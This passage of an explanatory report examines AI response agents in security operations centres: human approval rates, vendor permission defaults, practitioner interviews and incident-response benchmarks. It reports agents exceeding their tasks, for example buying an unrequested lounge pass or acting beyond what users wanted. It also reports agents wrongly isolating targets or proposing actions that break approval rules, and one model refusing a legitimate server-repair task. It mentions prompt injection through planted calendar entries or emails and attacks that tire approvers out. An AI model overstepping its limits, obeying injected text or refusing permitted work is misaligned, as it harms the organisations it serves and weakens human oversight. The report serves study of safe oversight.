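A SOC analyst who knows the network and will have to deal with the consequences of a mistake should do better than a paid volunteer. An outsourced analyst unfamiliar with the server would probably perform more like the volunteer.

### Skills that fade without practice

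Analysts keep learning what normal activity looks like by investigating alerts. If they only approve a tool's conclusions, they get less of that practice and may be less able to recognize when the tool is wrong or to investigate when it fails. New analysts may never develop these skills.

There is little direct evidence of this in SOCs. In Bono's trial, analysts with less than a year of experience found 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than their seniors did. Bono attributes the gap to junior analysts sorting reported emails more often in their daily work. That would fit a loss of skill through disuse, but the trial compared different people at one time, and the seniors may never have been good at this task.

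*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which students with coding agents did better on their first tasks but understood the code less. Those students failed to build a skill. To measure whether analysts lose skills they already have, researchers would have to follow the same analysts for years. A SOC can reduce the risk of skill loss by having analysts investigate some cases before they see the tool's verdict, which would also show how often the tool is wrong.

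### How often users of coding agents say yes

The largest body of data on approvals comes from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervise Claude Code, the company's AI agent for writing and running software. Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users, as they moved from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and stepping in (on the loop).

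Claude Code users who still saw approval prompts approved nearly all of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an approval rate of 93%, and the later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. Most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands, so a high rate does not prove carelessness. Measuring how well people review requires showing them requests known to be wrong.

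Anthropic tested how well people catch dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, in which an AI model reviews each action and blocks risky ones, stopped 89% of the same commands. It caught 800 that the testers approved, while the testers caught only six that it allowed. Adding the testers to the automated check would have raised its detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

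Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. The check also did worse on other cases, with an earlier version missing 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and isolating a production server would be one.

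Reports of actual damage suggest that part of the problem is what the prompts show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

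*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better prompts help. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name is harmless, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, using one of four kinds of prompt.

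| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

Adding information to the prompt cut unsafe approvals from 55% to 33%, but it more than doubled the time per decision and slightly increased wrong rejections. Organizing the same facts around the consequence lowered unsafe approvals further, to 24%, though that drop could be due to chance. Half the requests in this experiment were unsafe, which gave the volunteers good reason to look closely. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, as an approver at work would, and that may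 explain much of the gap between the two results.

### How far programming resembles incident response

A programmer who supervises a coding agent and an analyst who supervises a response tool both get technical requests, most of them fine, and have to work out what each one would do. But the programmer gave the agent its task and knows what it was supposed to achieve, while the analyst did not choose the attack and may never have seen the server. A mistaken isolation also interrupts other people immediately, whereas a programmer can often undo a bad edit before anyone else notices. An analyst who hesitates may give an attacker more time, but a programmer can leave a request unanswered without much harm.

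Analysts have other advantages over programmers as approvers. Judging alerts is part of an analyst's job, whereas a permission prompt interrupts a programmer's work. Analysts also see many false alerts, so they have more practice doubting what a tool reports.

Approvers' performance may depend most on how often they receive requests. A SOC that requires approval only for isolating servers might send an approver a few requests a month. A response agent that needed approval for every step would put its approver in much the same position as Anthropic's testers. Anthropic cautions that its findings about Claude Code may not apply in other fields.

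### Two hundred requests in a day

A hypothetical approver gets 200 requests a day, spends 20 seconds on each and approves 97% of them. That takes about 67 minutes a day and leaves six requests rejected. If ten of the 200 are wrong, at least four of those will be approved, even if all six rejections are correct. The table shows the average result for different detection rates, meaning the share of wrong requests that the approver rejects.

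| Detection rate | Where the rate comes from | Wrong requests stopped | Wrong requests carried out | Right requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Six rejections at random | 0.3 | 9.7 | 5.7 |
| 5% | Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts | 0.5 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 13.6% | All of Anthropic's testers | 1.4 | 8.6 | 4.6 |
| 46% | Wrong "malicious" verdicts in Bono's trial | 4.6 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | The maximum with six rejections | 6 | 4 | 0 |

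An approver who catches 13.6% of wrong requests works 49 minutes for each one stopped. To match the 89% detection rate of Anthropic's automated check, the approver would have to reject about nine requests a day, so even a 97% approval rate would be too high.

More time for each request would help, but the volume is too high to allow it. At ten minutes each, 200 requests a day would take more than 33 hours to review, and the queue would delay urgent responses.

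### Whether limits should replace approval prompts

In 2026 some security specialists argued that organizations should stop relying on approval prompts to control AI agents. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026), from its coverage of the Black Hat security conference, predicts that companies will soon deploy agents by the thousands. People cannot judge requests as fast as that many agents produce them. As requests increase, reviewers give each one less attention and start approving out of habit. The organization may then believe that a person checked every action when nobody did.

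Markus Nispel of the networking company Extreme Networks writes in TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI* that approval "can become a ritual without meaning" and that reviewing every action does not automatically make anyone accountable. He recommends giving each agent narrow permissions and time-limited access that people can revoke, then having people review the results and check that the agent stayed within its limits.

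A security operations team could let a response agent isolate office laptops but not domain controllers, stop it after ten isolations in an hour, and release each laptop automatically after a day. Unlike an approver's attention, these limits don't weaken between the first request and the 200th. They are also harder to manipulate than an approver. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind expects attacks that deliberately tire approvers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

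Limits on what a response agent may do can only cover situations that somebody foresaw. SecurityBrief New Zealand points out that blocking the same application could prevent a breach in one case and disrupt a critical business process in another. An agent allowed to isolate laptops would stay within its limits if it isolated a finance director's laptop an hour before the deadline to close an acquisition. An approver who knew about the deadline could choose a milder response.

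Anthropic's data give some support to this reply. Users most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). They also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some may have changed their minds rather than found an error, but they were clearly not approving plans out of habit.

However, fewer prompts do not guarantee more careful answers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. People who were asked to approve every action blocked 60% of these unwanted actions. Another group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of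 spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They saw an average of 11 prompts instead of 18 but blocked only 40% of the unwanted actions.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the rules did not work as firm limits. When the agent then asked about an action outside the task, these participants approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that saw every prompt. They may have assumed that their rules had filtered out the bad requests. Some may also have wanted a lounge pass. Yan added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

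The approver with 200 requests a day could instead spend the same 67 minutes on ten of them, almost seven minutes each. Suppose software selects the ten that could do the most harm, three of those are wrong, and the approver now catches 80% of wrong requests. The approver would stop 2.4 wrong requests a day instead of 1.4, and they would be among those that could do the most harm. Limits or automated checks would have to handle the other 190.

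Those ten requests should go to people who know the affected systems, and the prompts should describe the effect of the action. The head of payroll can judge almost nothing from "Isolate SRV-0412?", but can decide better than the analyst or the software when the prompt reads "Isolating this server will stop tomorrow's salary payments." Approvers also need more choices than yes and no. The *Singapore Consensus* describes an option on Amazon's agent platform that lets a person change an action's details before it runs. With that option, an approver could block the server's connection to the attacker and leave the payment system running.

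## What language-model response agents are allowed to do in practice

A response agent, built on a large language model, chooses each step after reading the result of the last one, whereas a playbook follows steps that somebody wrote beforehand. By late 2026 several security companies offered such agents. Most of these companies let their agents investigate alerts alone but left containment to people unless the customer decided otherwise.

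### One investigation, step by step

Suppose that a sales manager's account signs in from Chicago and, 40 minutes later, from Lisbon. Nobody can travel that fast, so a detection rule raises an alert. A playbook for this alert might look up the reputation of the foreign address and, if it is bad, ask an analyst to approve disabling the account. An agent could proceed like this:

1. The software that runs the model gives it the alert, written instructions and a list of tools, such as a search of the sign-in logs.
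2. The model requests the account's sign-ins for the past month. The software runs the search and adds the result to the text the model is working from. Every earlier sign-in came from Chicago, which makes Lisbon look suspicious.
3. The model requests the manager's calendar. An entry reads "Lisbon trade fair, back Friday", so the Chicago sign-in is now the strange one.
4. The model requests the details of the Chicago session. It came from an unknown device and created a mailbox rule that hides every message containing the word "invoice".
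5. The model searches for other accounts that signed in from the same Chicago address and finds two.
6. It composes a plan: end the sessions of all three accounts, require new passwords, delete the mailbox rule and leave the manager's laptop alone.
7. The software compares each action with the agent's permissions, then carries it out, asks a person or refuses.

The playbook would have checked the Lisbon address, found nothing wrong and perhaps closed the alert. Its author could have added a calendar check, but only after thinking of this case. Ordinary playbook software also cannot easily interpret a note written for colleagues.

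This flexibility makes an agent harder to approve in advance. A legal department can read a playbook before anyone uses it, but the plan in step 6 does not exist until the attack is under way, and the same alert might lead to a different plan the next day. A team can settle beforehand only which tools the agent has and which actions pass step 7 without a person.

Attackers can also manipulate the model through the free text it reads. An intruder in the manager's mailbox could add a fake trip to the calendar, or send an email containing instructions for the model, a technique called prompt injection.

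Some products mix the two designs. CrowdStrike lets customers insert a language model into a fixed workflow, for example to interpret a suspicious email before the workflow continues. The company contrasts this with the "rigid playbooks" of older SOAR tools. But rigidity helps the people who have to approve the automation, because a fixed sequence can take only the steps they have reviewed.

### Permissions and defaults

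Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent extends the phishing agent from Bono's trial. Microsoft launched it in March for alerts about emails, accounts and cloud systems (Microsoft, 2026). The account and cloud versions were still in preview in May, according to Microsoft's documentation.

A customer's security administrator has to set up the agent, choose which types of alert it handles, and give it an identity with its own permissions. The agent then runs whenever a matching alert appears. It either marks the alert as a false positive and closes it or, if it classifies the alert as real, leaves the incident open for an analyst. In both cases it records its reasons and the steps it took.

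The agent's permissions let it read security data and manage alerts, but not isolate a computer or disable an account, so the most consequential thing it can do on its own is close an alert. Bono's trial offers some support for letting it close emails without review, but the trial covered only emails that users had reported, so it provides little evidence about stolen accounts or compromised cloud servers. The agent can learn from analysts' corrections only for email and similar messages, and a correction affects later verdicts only if an analyst explicitly chooses to apply it.

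CrowdStrike's agents do even less by default. CrowdStrike's *Charlotte AI* explains that the system takes no automated response actions unless a customer configures them, although the company advertises it as one that "reasons, decides, and acts at machine speed". The ready-made agents produce only information, summaries and recommendations. An authorized member of the customer's security team must enable any action that changes the customer's systems, and can let each one run without approval or require it. CrowdStrike's *Charlotte Agentic SOAR* describes the same choice for whole workflows, from approval by a person to fully autonomous execution.

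CrowdStrike reports that Charlotte's judgments of alerts are over 98% accurate, measured by agreement with its own expert analysts. A customer would need to know how the errors divide between missed threats and false alarms before letting the agent act on its judgments. If only 2% of alerts were real threats, software that called every alert harmless would also agree with perfect experts 98% of the time.

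Microsoft's newer system, Project Perception, has a wider range of tasks. Its "red" agents look for security weaknesses, "blue" agents investigate threats, and "green" agents rank risks and recommend defenses. Foley (2026) reports that a preview was due to start on August 3 for customers already testing a related Microsoft product. Microsoft promises customers "a human in control of every critical decision". According to Futurum's *Microsoft’s Project Perception Bets on Agents That Act, Not Just Alert*, consequential actions require human approval, and Microsoft held autonomous remediation back from the first preview.

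That promise is stricter than Microsoft's policy for automatic attack disruption, which acts without approval. Microsoft had years of results to support that policy, but no comparable record for Perception when the preview began. The United Nations University points out that a good benchmark score does not show that a system can safely repair production systems, and that the most important evidence will come from real deployments.

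Blackpoint Cyber, which monitors customers' systems, gave its agent more freedom. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) reports that the agent, generally available since July, contains high-confidence threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts by itself. Accounts are a sensible place to start because wrongly disabling one usually stops only one person's work and is quick to undo.

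| Product | What runs alone | What waits for a person | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent | Judging alerts and closing false ones | Any response to a real attack | Off until an administrator sets it up |
| CrowdStrike's Charlotte AI | Investigating and recommending; other actions if the customer allows them | Whatever the customer puts behind approval | No automated response actions |
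| Microsoft's Project Perception, first preview | Finding weaknesses, investigating and ranking risks | Consequential actions | No autonomous remediation |
| Blackpoint's SOC Agent | Containing high-confidence threats to accounts | Probably less certain cases | Built to contain threats autonomously |

The defaults probably determine whether many customers require human approval. Microsoft made full automation the default for removing malicious files in 2020, so customers who wanted to keep the approval step had to opt out. CrowdStrike's agents require approval until a customer writes rules that remove it, which a small SOC may never find time to do.

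### Twenty-five practitioners on what agents should do

In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organizations: seven analysts, nine engineers, six managers or security chiefs, and three red teamers, who test defenses by attacking them. All had used language models. Each participant listed possible uses, placed them on a grid of impact and feasibility, drew an ideal workflow, and then argued against it.

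Most participants preferred assistance to automation. They rated writing incident reports as valuable and feasible, but thought analyzing incidents was not yet feasible. For planning a response, they wanted the models to support people, who would keep final responsibility.

Analysts disagreed about locking accounts automatically. One considered a delay more dangerous than a mistake by the model: "If an account is accidentally locked, it's not a big deal". An administrator could unlock it the next day. Another thought automated actions were too risky. The first worked in an in-house SOC and the second for a managed service, which may explain some of the difference, since a provider that wrongly locks an account has to answer to a customer. The harm also depends on the account, since losing access overnight hardly matters to most office workers but could matter a great deal to an on-call engineer.

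Security chiefs put more weight on volume and considered automation essential. One, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, had already automated parts of incident response with a language model. This participant's example was sorting "impossible traveler" alerts like the one about the sales manager, which shows that the model was used to assess alerts in production, but not necessarily to contain attacks.

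A SOC manager described a model that, lacking local knowledge, kept flagging the company's nightly backups as possible data theft because large encrypted transfers at night fit the pattern. If the model had been able to isolate servers, it might have interrupted the backups every night. The manager also worried that a wrong containment action could block a legitimate partner or cut off a critical server.

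About half of the participants blamed such errors on missing context, not on the model. Many SOCs' tools do not work well together, so the backup schedule may be in a system that the agent cannot search. One common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers. Nearly all participants mentioned it, but only one reported using it.

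Participants feared missed attacks more than false alarms, and most wanted models to lean toward false positives. One red teamer explained that people could then make the final check. The preference makes sense only while that check exists, because a false positive then just gives an analyst another alert to dismiss. If someone removes the approval step without retuning the model, it will disconnect healthy machines.

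An approval step can also disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. The manager with the backup problem expected people to skip one review because the model had been working well, then skip more, until the model was making decisions "and we are not even noticing it". A few participants admitted they did not always verify a model's output. An organization's written policy may therefore describe more human control than its analysts exercise.

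Beliefs about the law differed too. One European participant was convinced that no regulations applied, while another called regulations "showstoppers", especially for automation with language models. Even if the law does not require human approval for most response actions, a team that believes it does may keep the approval step.

The red teamers worried most about giving these tools powerful permissions. One had found that a badly configured AI assistant, Microsoft Copilot, exposed every employee's salary. An analyst warned that prompt injection could let an attacker take over a model completely. If an agent had permission to isolate computers, such an attacker could use it to shut down the company's systems.

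Thurner and colleagues recorded perceptions and did not test any models. The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026, so some of the complaints concern models that companies have since replaced. One engineer was still testing automatic report writing when interviewed and later told the researchers it had gone into production. The interviews focused on general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, not on agents connected to a company's security tools. Participants were mostly from Western Europe and volunteered for a study about language models, so they may have been more interested in the technology than other SOC staff.

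The study distinguishes uses and problems based on experience from those based on expectation, but it counts one as based on experience if even one participant had encountered it. The paper's reviewers objected that this could make a finding look better grounded than it was.

### Surveys of adoption and trust

Across the 2026 surveys, many SOCs use AI agents and few want them to work without oversight, but estimates of use range from about a third to about two-thirds. The research company Omdia conducted three of the surveys. Google commissioned the one in DeMattia and Gruber's *The Agentic SOC* (2026), Rapid7 paid for the one in its *AI Is Working in the SOC* (2026), and Splunk, which sells a SIEM platform, distributes the third as *An Autonomous Security Operations Center Is Within Reach*. Strike48 and Cyware, whose results TechIntelPro reports, ran smaller surveys and also sell security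 software.

| Company behind the survey | Respondents | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 300 in North America | 31% use agents in production; 40% name the reliability of agents' decisions and actions as a top concern |
| Splunk | 400 | 65% already use agentic AI; 56% expect a fully autonomous SOC within three years |
| Rapid7 | 500 on three continents or more | 92% say AI enhances analysts and does not replace them; 41% worry about over-reliance |
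| Strike48 | 100 security leaders | 84% think agents should do first-level SOC work; 22% are ready to automate it fully |
| Cyware | Over 100 at a security conference | 77% prefer tools that work under analyst oversight; 32% have defined rules for AI security tools |

The gap between 31% and 65% probably comes from the questions and samples, since a SOC that is trying out an agent could truthfully say that it uses one but not that it has one in production. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) gives a figure closer to the lower one. In a survey by Dropzone AI, which sells agents for investigating alerts, 39% of respondents used AI in full production, and the same share used it for autonomous investigations.

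None of these figures gives the share of SOCs whose agents can contain an attack without approval. Strike48's 22% comes closest, but it covers first-level work, which is mainly sorting alerts. The Google survey weakly suggests that practitioners would allow agents to do more than vendors' defaults do. When respondents chose up to five tasks that suit agents, 29% included automated incident response and only 22% included sorting alerts. But incident response also covers work such as collecting evidence, so respondents may not have been thinking of containment.

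In the Google survey, 87% of respondents called proven reliability and hands-on validation critical or important for letting agents carry out core security work. Reported satisfaction is poor evidence of that reliability. In Rapid7's *AI is Working in the SOC* (2026), 97% of respondents reported positive outcomes from AI, but a team can be pleased with faster reports without knowing how often an agent would isolate the wrong machine.

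The Dropzone survey also suggests that caution may leave many alerts unexamined. Respondents' organizations never investigated or validated 55% of their alerts, and only 2% of organizations fully investigated every alert. An agent's judgment is imperfect, but nobody would otherwise assess the alerts that go unopened. This is a strong argument for letting agents investigate alerts, but a weaker one for letting them contain threats, because an agent that finds something serious can still call a person.

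### Whether a SOC can ever be autonomous

The 56% who expect a fully autonomous SOC within three years disagree with Gartner's December 18, 2024 report, "There Will Never Be an Autonomous SOC".

The case for autonomy is mostly about scale. Writing for Splunk, Mitra argues in *Building a Trusted Autonomous SOC Beyond Human Scale* that threats are growing faster than security teams and that organizations "can't hire their way out". Microsoft's *Rethinking security for the age of AI* similarly argues that defenses built for human attackers cannot keep up with the speed of attacks by AI agents. Both companies sell the kind of solution they recommend, but independent evidence of long approval queues and unread alerts supports part of their argument.

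Gartner expects people's work to change rather than disappear. According to Riedel Networks' German summary, *Gartner Report*, senior analysts and staff who can program will become more valuable as SOCs use automation and AI every day. Automation would also free time for other skills, such as finding weaknesses before attackers do. *安全运营中心如何以安全的方式加快实现AI增强* (Shoard, 2026), a later Gartner research note published in Chinese, warns that AI automation can erode skills, encourage over-reliance and misdirect budgets. These risks are reasons to keep people involved, but they do not prove that a SOC cannot run without them.

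The Nation's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?* gives two arguments that full autonomy is impossible. The first is that it would require perfect accuracy. That standard is too strict, because human approvers also make mistakes. The second is that by the time a team has automated one problem, ten new ones have appeared. This was a serious obstacle for playbooks, which people had to write and repair. It is less serious for an agent that can plan a response to a case nobody anticipated, if it has the information and permissions it needs.

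Anton Chuvakin, a former Gartner analyst, agrees with the prediction and, in *A Brief Guide for Dealing with ‘Humanless SOC’ Idiots*, calls people who expect a SOC with no humans anywhere "delusional". But he is milder about autonomous response to intrusions, which, according to Cybersecurity Dive, he classed as "plausible but risky" rather than as something AI could not do in the near or medium term.

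Much of the dispute therefore depends on what "autonomous" means. Splunk's "Trusted Autonomous SOC" keeps human oversight, and 84% of the organizations in its survey described their current approach as AI-assisted or AI-augmented. If agents handled every alert and isolated every laptop while five people set the limits, audited the results and dealt with the factory, Splunk might call the SOC autonomous, but Chuvakin would not call it humanless.

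Gartner made its prediction three months before Microsoft introduced its phishing agent, so the products have changed more than the arguments. Humans may find it harder to keep supervising agents than Gartner's title implies. Dennis Xu, a Gartner research vice president, told an audience that employees would probably never keep up with how fast companies build agents, and proposed using agents to monitor other agents, though not soon.

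## How language-model agents perform when tested on incident response

Whether a SOC can let a response agent act alone depends on how often the agent would make mistakes and what kind. Three studies from 2026 tested language models on different parts of the job: choosing what to contain, planning the cleanup of a compromised machine, and following approval rules. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, but the studies are still useful because they separate kinds of mistakes that a single accuracy figure would hide.

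### Restraint: how often agents contained the wrong thing

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four language models on responding to simulated incidents. In each one, an attacker sends a phishing email, uses a stolen password, moves to other machines, reaches sensitive data and tries to send it out. Another language model plays the attacker within fixed rules. The model under test can search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate a computer, block a domain, reset a user's account and file a report. It has 15 steps, and the attack advances unless the model contains it.

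Each model handled 40 incidents:

| Model | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with at least one wrong containment | Average step of first containment | Containment actions that followed a check of trusted evidence about the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 | 39.2% |

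The rates of wrong containment measure the share of incidents in which a model took at least one wrong action. A model that isolates the attacker's foothold but also resets one innocent user's account therefore gets the same mark as a model that isolates every computer in the company. Barnes also divided wrong actions by correct ones and got about 0.43 for all four models, which means roughly 30% of the actions were wrong. The two measures are compatible, because an agent that takes four actions, each with an independent 30% chance of being wrong, will make at least one mistake 76% of the time.

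Claude Sonnet 4.5 contained nothing in 15 of the 40 incidents, which is the main reason it looks like the most restrained model. It made at least one mistake in 18 of the 25 incidents where it acted, or 72%. DeepSeek 3.2 acted in 37 incidents and made a mistake in 70% of them. Claude waited much longer than GPT-5.2 before its first containment but was hardly more likely to have checked its target beforehand.

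Every incident in the test was a real attack, so doing nothing was also a failure, but OpenSec's scoring does not penalize it. A correct containment action earns one point and a wrong one loses half a point, up to a cap, so acting raises the expected score whenever the action has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. DeepSeek got the highest total score and Claude the lowest. Barnes warns that the total alone is not enough to decide whether a model is ready for use.

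How much a 30% error rate matters depends on the target. The formula for acting without approval gave a threshold of 2.4% for the hypothetical laptop and 91% for the production server, so a 70% chance of being right is more than enough for the laptop but too low for the server. OpenSec counts all wrong actions equally, so its results do not show whether the models were more careful with important machines. In a working SOC, where most alerts do not come from successful attacks, a larger share of containment actions would probably be wrong than in the test.

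Barnes had no human results for comparison, and analysts limited to 15 steps might also contain too much. Security Today's *First LLM Benchmark Provides Vendors and SOC Teams Needed Guidance* (2025) compares models with people on a test by the security company Simbian. Leading models completed 61% to 67% of the tasks, while the best analysts scored 73% to 85%. But those analysts had help from Simbian's AI, and the tasks were about investigating attacks, so the comparison does not show how often a person would isolate the wrong machine.

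While developing OpenSec, Barnes found that models were less likely to take containment action when the logs and emails lacked realistic details about their origin. A test with unrealistic evidence could therefore make an agent seem more cautious than it would be in real use. Text that the attacker had planted in the evidence also sometimes influenced the models' actions.

Barnes tried to teach restraint to a small open model, Qwen3-4B, by training it on the simulated incidents. The trained model contained something in 75% of incidents and made at least one mistake in 70%, no clear improvement over the larger models. The experiment was preliminary, and Barnes suggests that a model may first need examples of good responses to copy.

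### Completeness: how much of the cleanup agents planned

After an attack is contained, somebody still has to repair the compromised machine. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, tested how well models plan that repair. The researchers attacked ten of their own cloud servers and saved a copy of each disk. They gave 23 models the copies, along with alerts and scan results from a security product. Each model had to report what had happened and write a repair plan, which nobody carried out.

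On one server, the attacker guesses a weak administrator password, installs a program that mines cryptocurrency and sets up three ways to keep it running. Deleting the program removes the visible problem, but the program may come back if one of the three mechanisms survives, and the attacker may return if the password stays the same. Across the ten servers, only 30% to 40% of the attacker's actions could set off alerts. The rest left traces that a model would find only by searching the disk.

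Security experts divided the work into 280 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, a model could earn up to three points for detection (finding the problem, giving evidence for it and identifying its cause) and up to two for planning (proposing a fix that was correct and complete). Three language models graded the reports. A human expert graded a sample without seeing their scores and agreed with them closely.

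| Model | Detection | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.0% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 78.0% | 54.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.2% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8% | 31.5% |

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, 72.4%, but that covers only nine of the ten servers. It refused for safety reasons to work on the tenth, which had been attacked through a self-spreading malicious software package. Counting the refusal as zero would lower its average to about 65% and move it from first place to seventh.

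All 23 models scored lower for planning than for detection, and none fully detected and repaired the problems on any server. The plans usually began with a correct step, such as stopping the malicious program, but often left out the next steps of changing leaked passwords, blocking the connection to the attacker, and checking that the server's normal services still worked. Models also missed many of the hidden mechanisms that let an attacker return, averaging 58.8% for detecting them, compared with 75.4% for malicious programs, files and addresses.

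Models also struggled to find hidden activity in a test of threat hunting, the search for attacks that may not have raised an alert. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports that Simbian gave 11 models up to 50 searches to find malicious events among 75,000 to 135,000 log records. No model met the passing standard, which was to find more than half of the events for every type of attacker behavior in the test.

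An approval gate gives little protection against an incomplete plan. The approver can reject a bad action, but a list of sensible ones doesn't show that a password reset is missing. Approval may even make matters worse if the team then reconnects the server, believing the cleanup is finished.

Incomplete plans can still improve on existing tools. Wang and colleagues ran a commercial scanner on the same disks. It scored 43.6% for detecting malicious items and 2.1% for detecting the mechanisms that let an attacker return, and it offered no repair plan. The researchers did not test human responders on the same task, so it is unknown how far the models are from a competent team. The checkpoints also mostly cover problems that exist on the servers, so the scores are a poor guide to how often a model would recommend removing something harmless.

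Much of the weakness may come from poor procedure, which is easier to correct than a lack of knowledge. Wang and colleagues gave some models a written routine based on how Alibaba's incident responders work. It contained no answers for any of the ten servers. GPT-5.4's planning score on the cryptocurrency server rose from 26% to 83%, and Claude Opus 4.7's score for planning the removal of the attacker's hidden mechanisms rose from 49% to 75%. The routine was in effect a playbook, with the same drawback. GLM-5.1's detection scores fell by 11 and 12 points on two servers, probably because it stopped searching after working through the listed categories.

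### Compliance: whether agents kept to approval rules

In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to propose responses to 200 closed incidents from the SOC of a financial-sector organization. For each incident, the models chose from five actions: collect evidence, isolate a machine, reset administrator passwords, block an outside address, or restore a machine to service. The models could not carry out their plans.

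The SOC's rules required approval for isolating or restoring a machine. A plan broke the rules if it included either action and the incident record showed no sign of approval. Two other rules, about mandatory containment and collecting evidence before a restoration, never applied. Each model planned every incident twice, once with the rules written out in its instructions and once without. In both versions, the list of actions marked the ones that needed approval.

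| Who wrote the plan | Plans that broke a rule, without the rules in the instructions | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |
| The SOC's analysts | 0% | |

A program then checked all 800 model-written plans against fixed rules and removed 466 actions that lacked approval (431 restorations and 35 isolations). The program did not use a language model, so the same plan always got the same result.

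The analysts' perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because Barbieri and colleagues did not have the organization's approval logs and inferred approval from the tasks that analysts had recorded. Those records contained no restorations, perhaps because another team did that work. The program removed 466 actions, exactly the number of restorations and isolations that the models proposed and the analysts had not carried out. A model therefore seems to have been counted as breaking a rule whenever it proposed one of these two actions and the analysts had not taken it. The analysts could hardly have broken a rule by that standard. The standard also explains why the program never removed a step that the analysts had taken, which Barbieri and colleagues present as evidence that the check does not make plans less useful.

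Proposing an action to an analyst is also different from taking it without permission. A plan was a list of actions with no place to write "if the system owner agrees", so a model that left the analyst to get approval would have produced the same list as one that ignored the rule.

Barbieri and colleagues do not identify why the same text had opposite effects on the two models, but they mention differences in safeguards, in how models rank instructions and in their planning habits as possible causes. The change in GPT-5.2 was small, so Claude's increase is the main result to explain. Nearly all of its extra violations were restorations, which rose from 65 to 173 in 200 plans, while isolations went from eight to nine. Mentioning restoration in the rules may have prompted Claude to add it to its plans as a step in handling an incident. Instructions that mentioned restoration without stating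 a rule would test this.

*Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026) describes a small demonstration in which researchers asked a DeepSeek model whether to shut down a computer immediately during a suspected ransomware attack. The model's answer changed when they reworded the question, even though the meaning stayed the same. A team that has tested an agent with one set of instructions therefore can't assume that a clearer version will work as well, which is a reason to enforce approval rules outside the model.

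SOCpilot also found that the models left out steps the analysts had taken. Across the 800 plans, they omitted an administrator password reset 515 times. SecRespond found the same kind of omission with different models and incidents, so it is less likely to be a result of how either test was designed.

*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 papers and concludes that researchers have built agents that can act, but not yet agents whose authority is limited or whose behavior people can audit.

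OpenSec shows agents acting without enough restraint, and SecRespond shows them leaving responses incomplete. SOCpilot shows them failing to follow approval rules, though it separates this failure less cleanly from others. A SOC needs different checks for each failure. An approver who knows the network can reject an unnecessary isolation, and a fixed program can block a restoration that nobody approved. Someone has to inspect the systems after the agent has finished to catch a missing password reset.

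### What newer models may have changed

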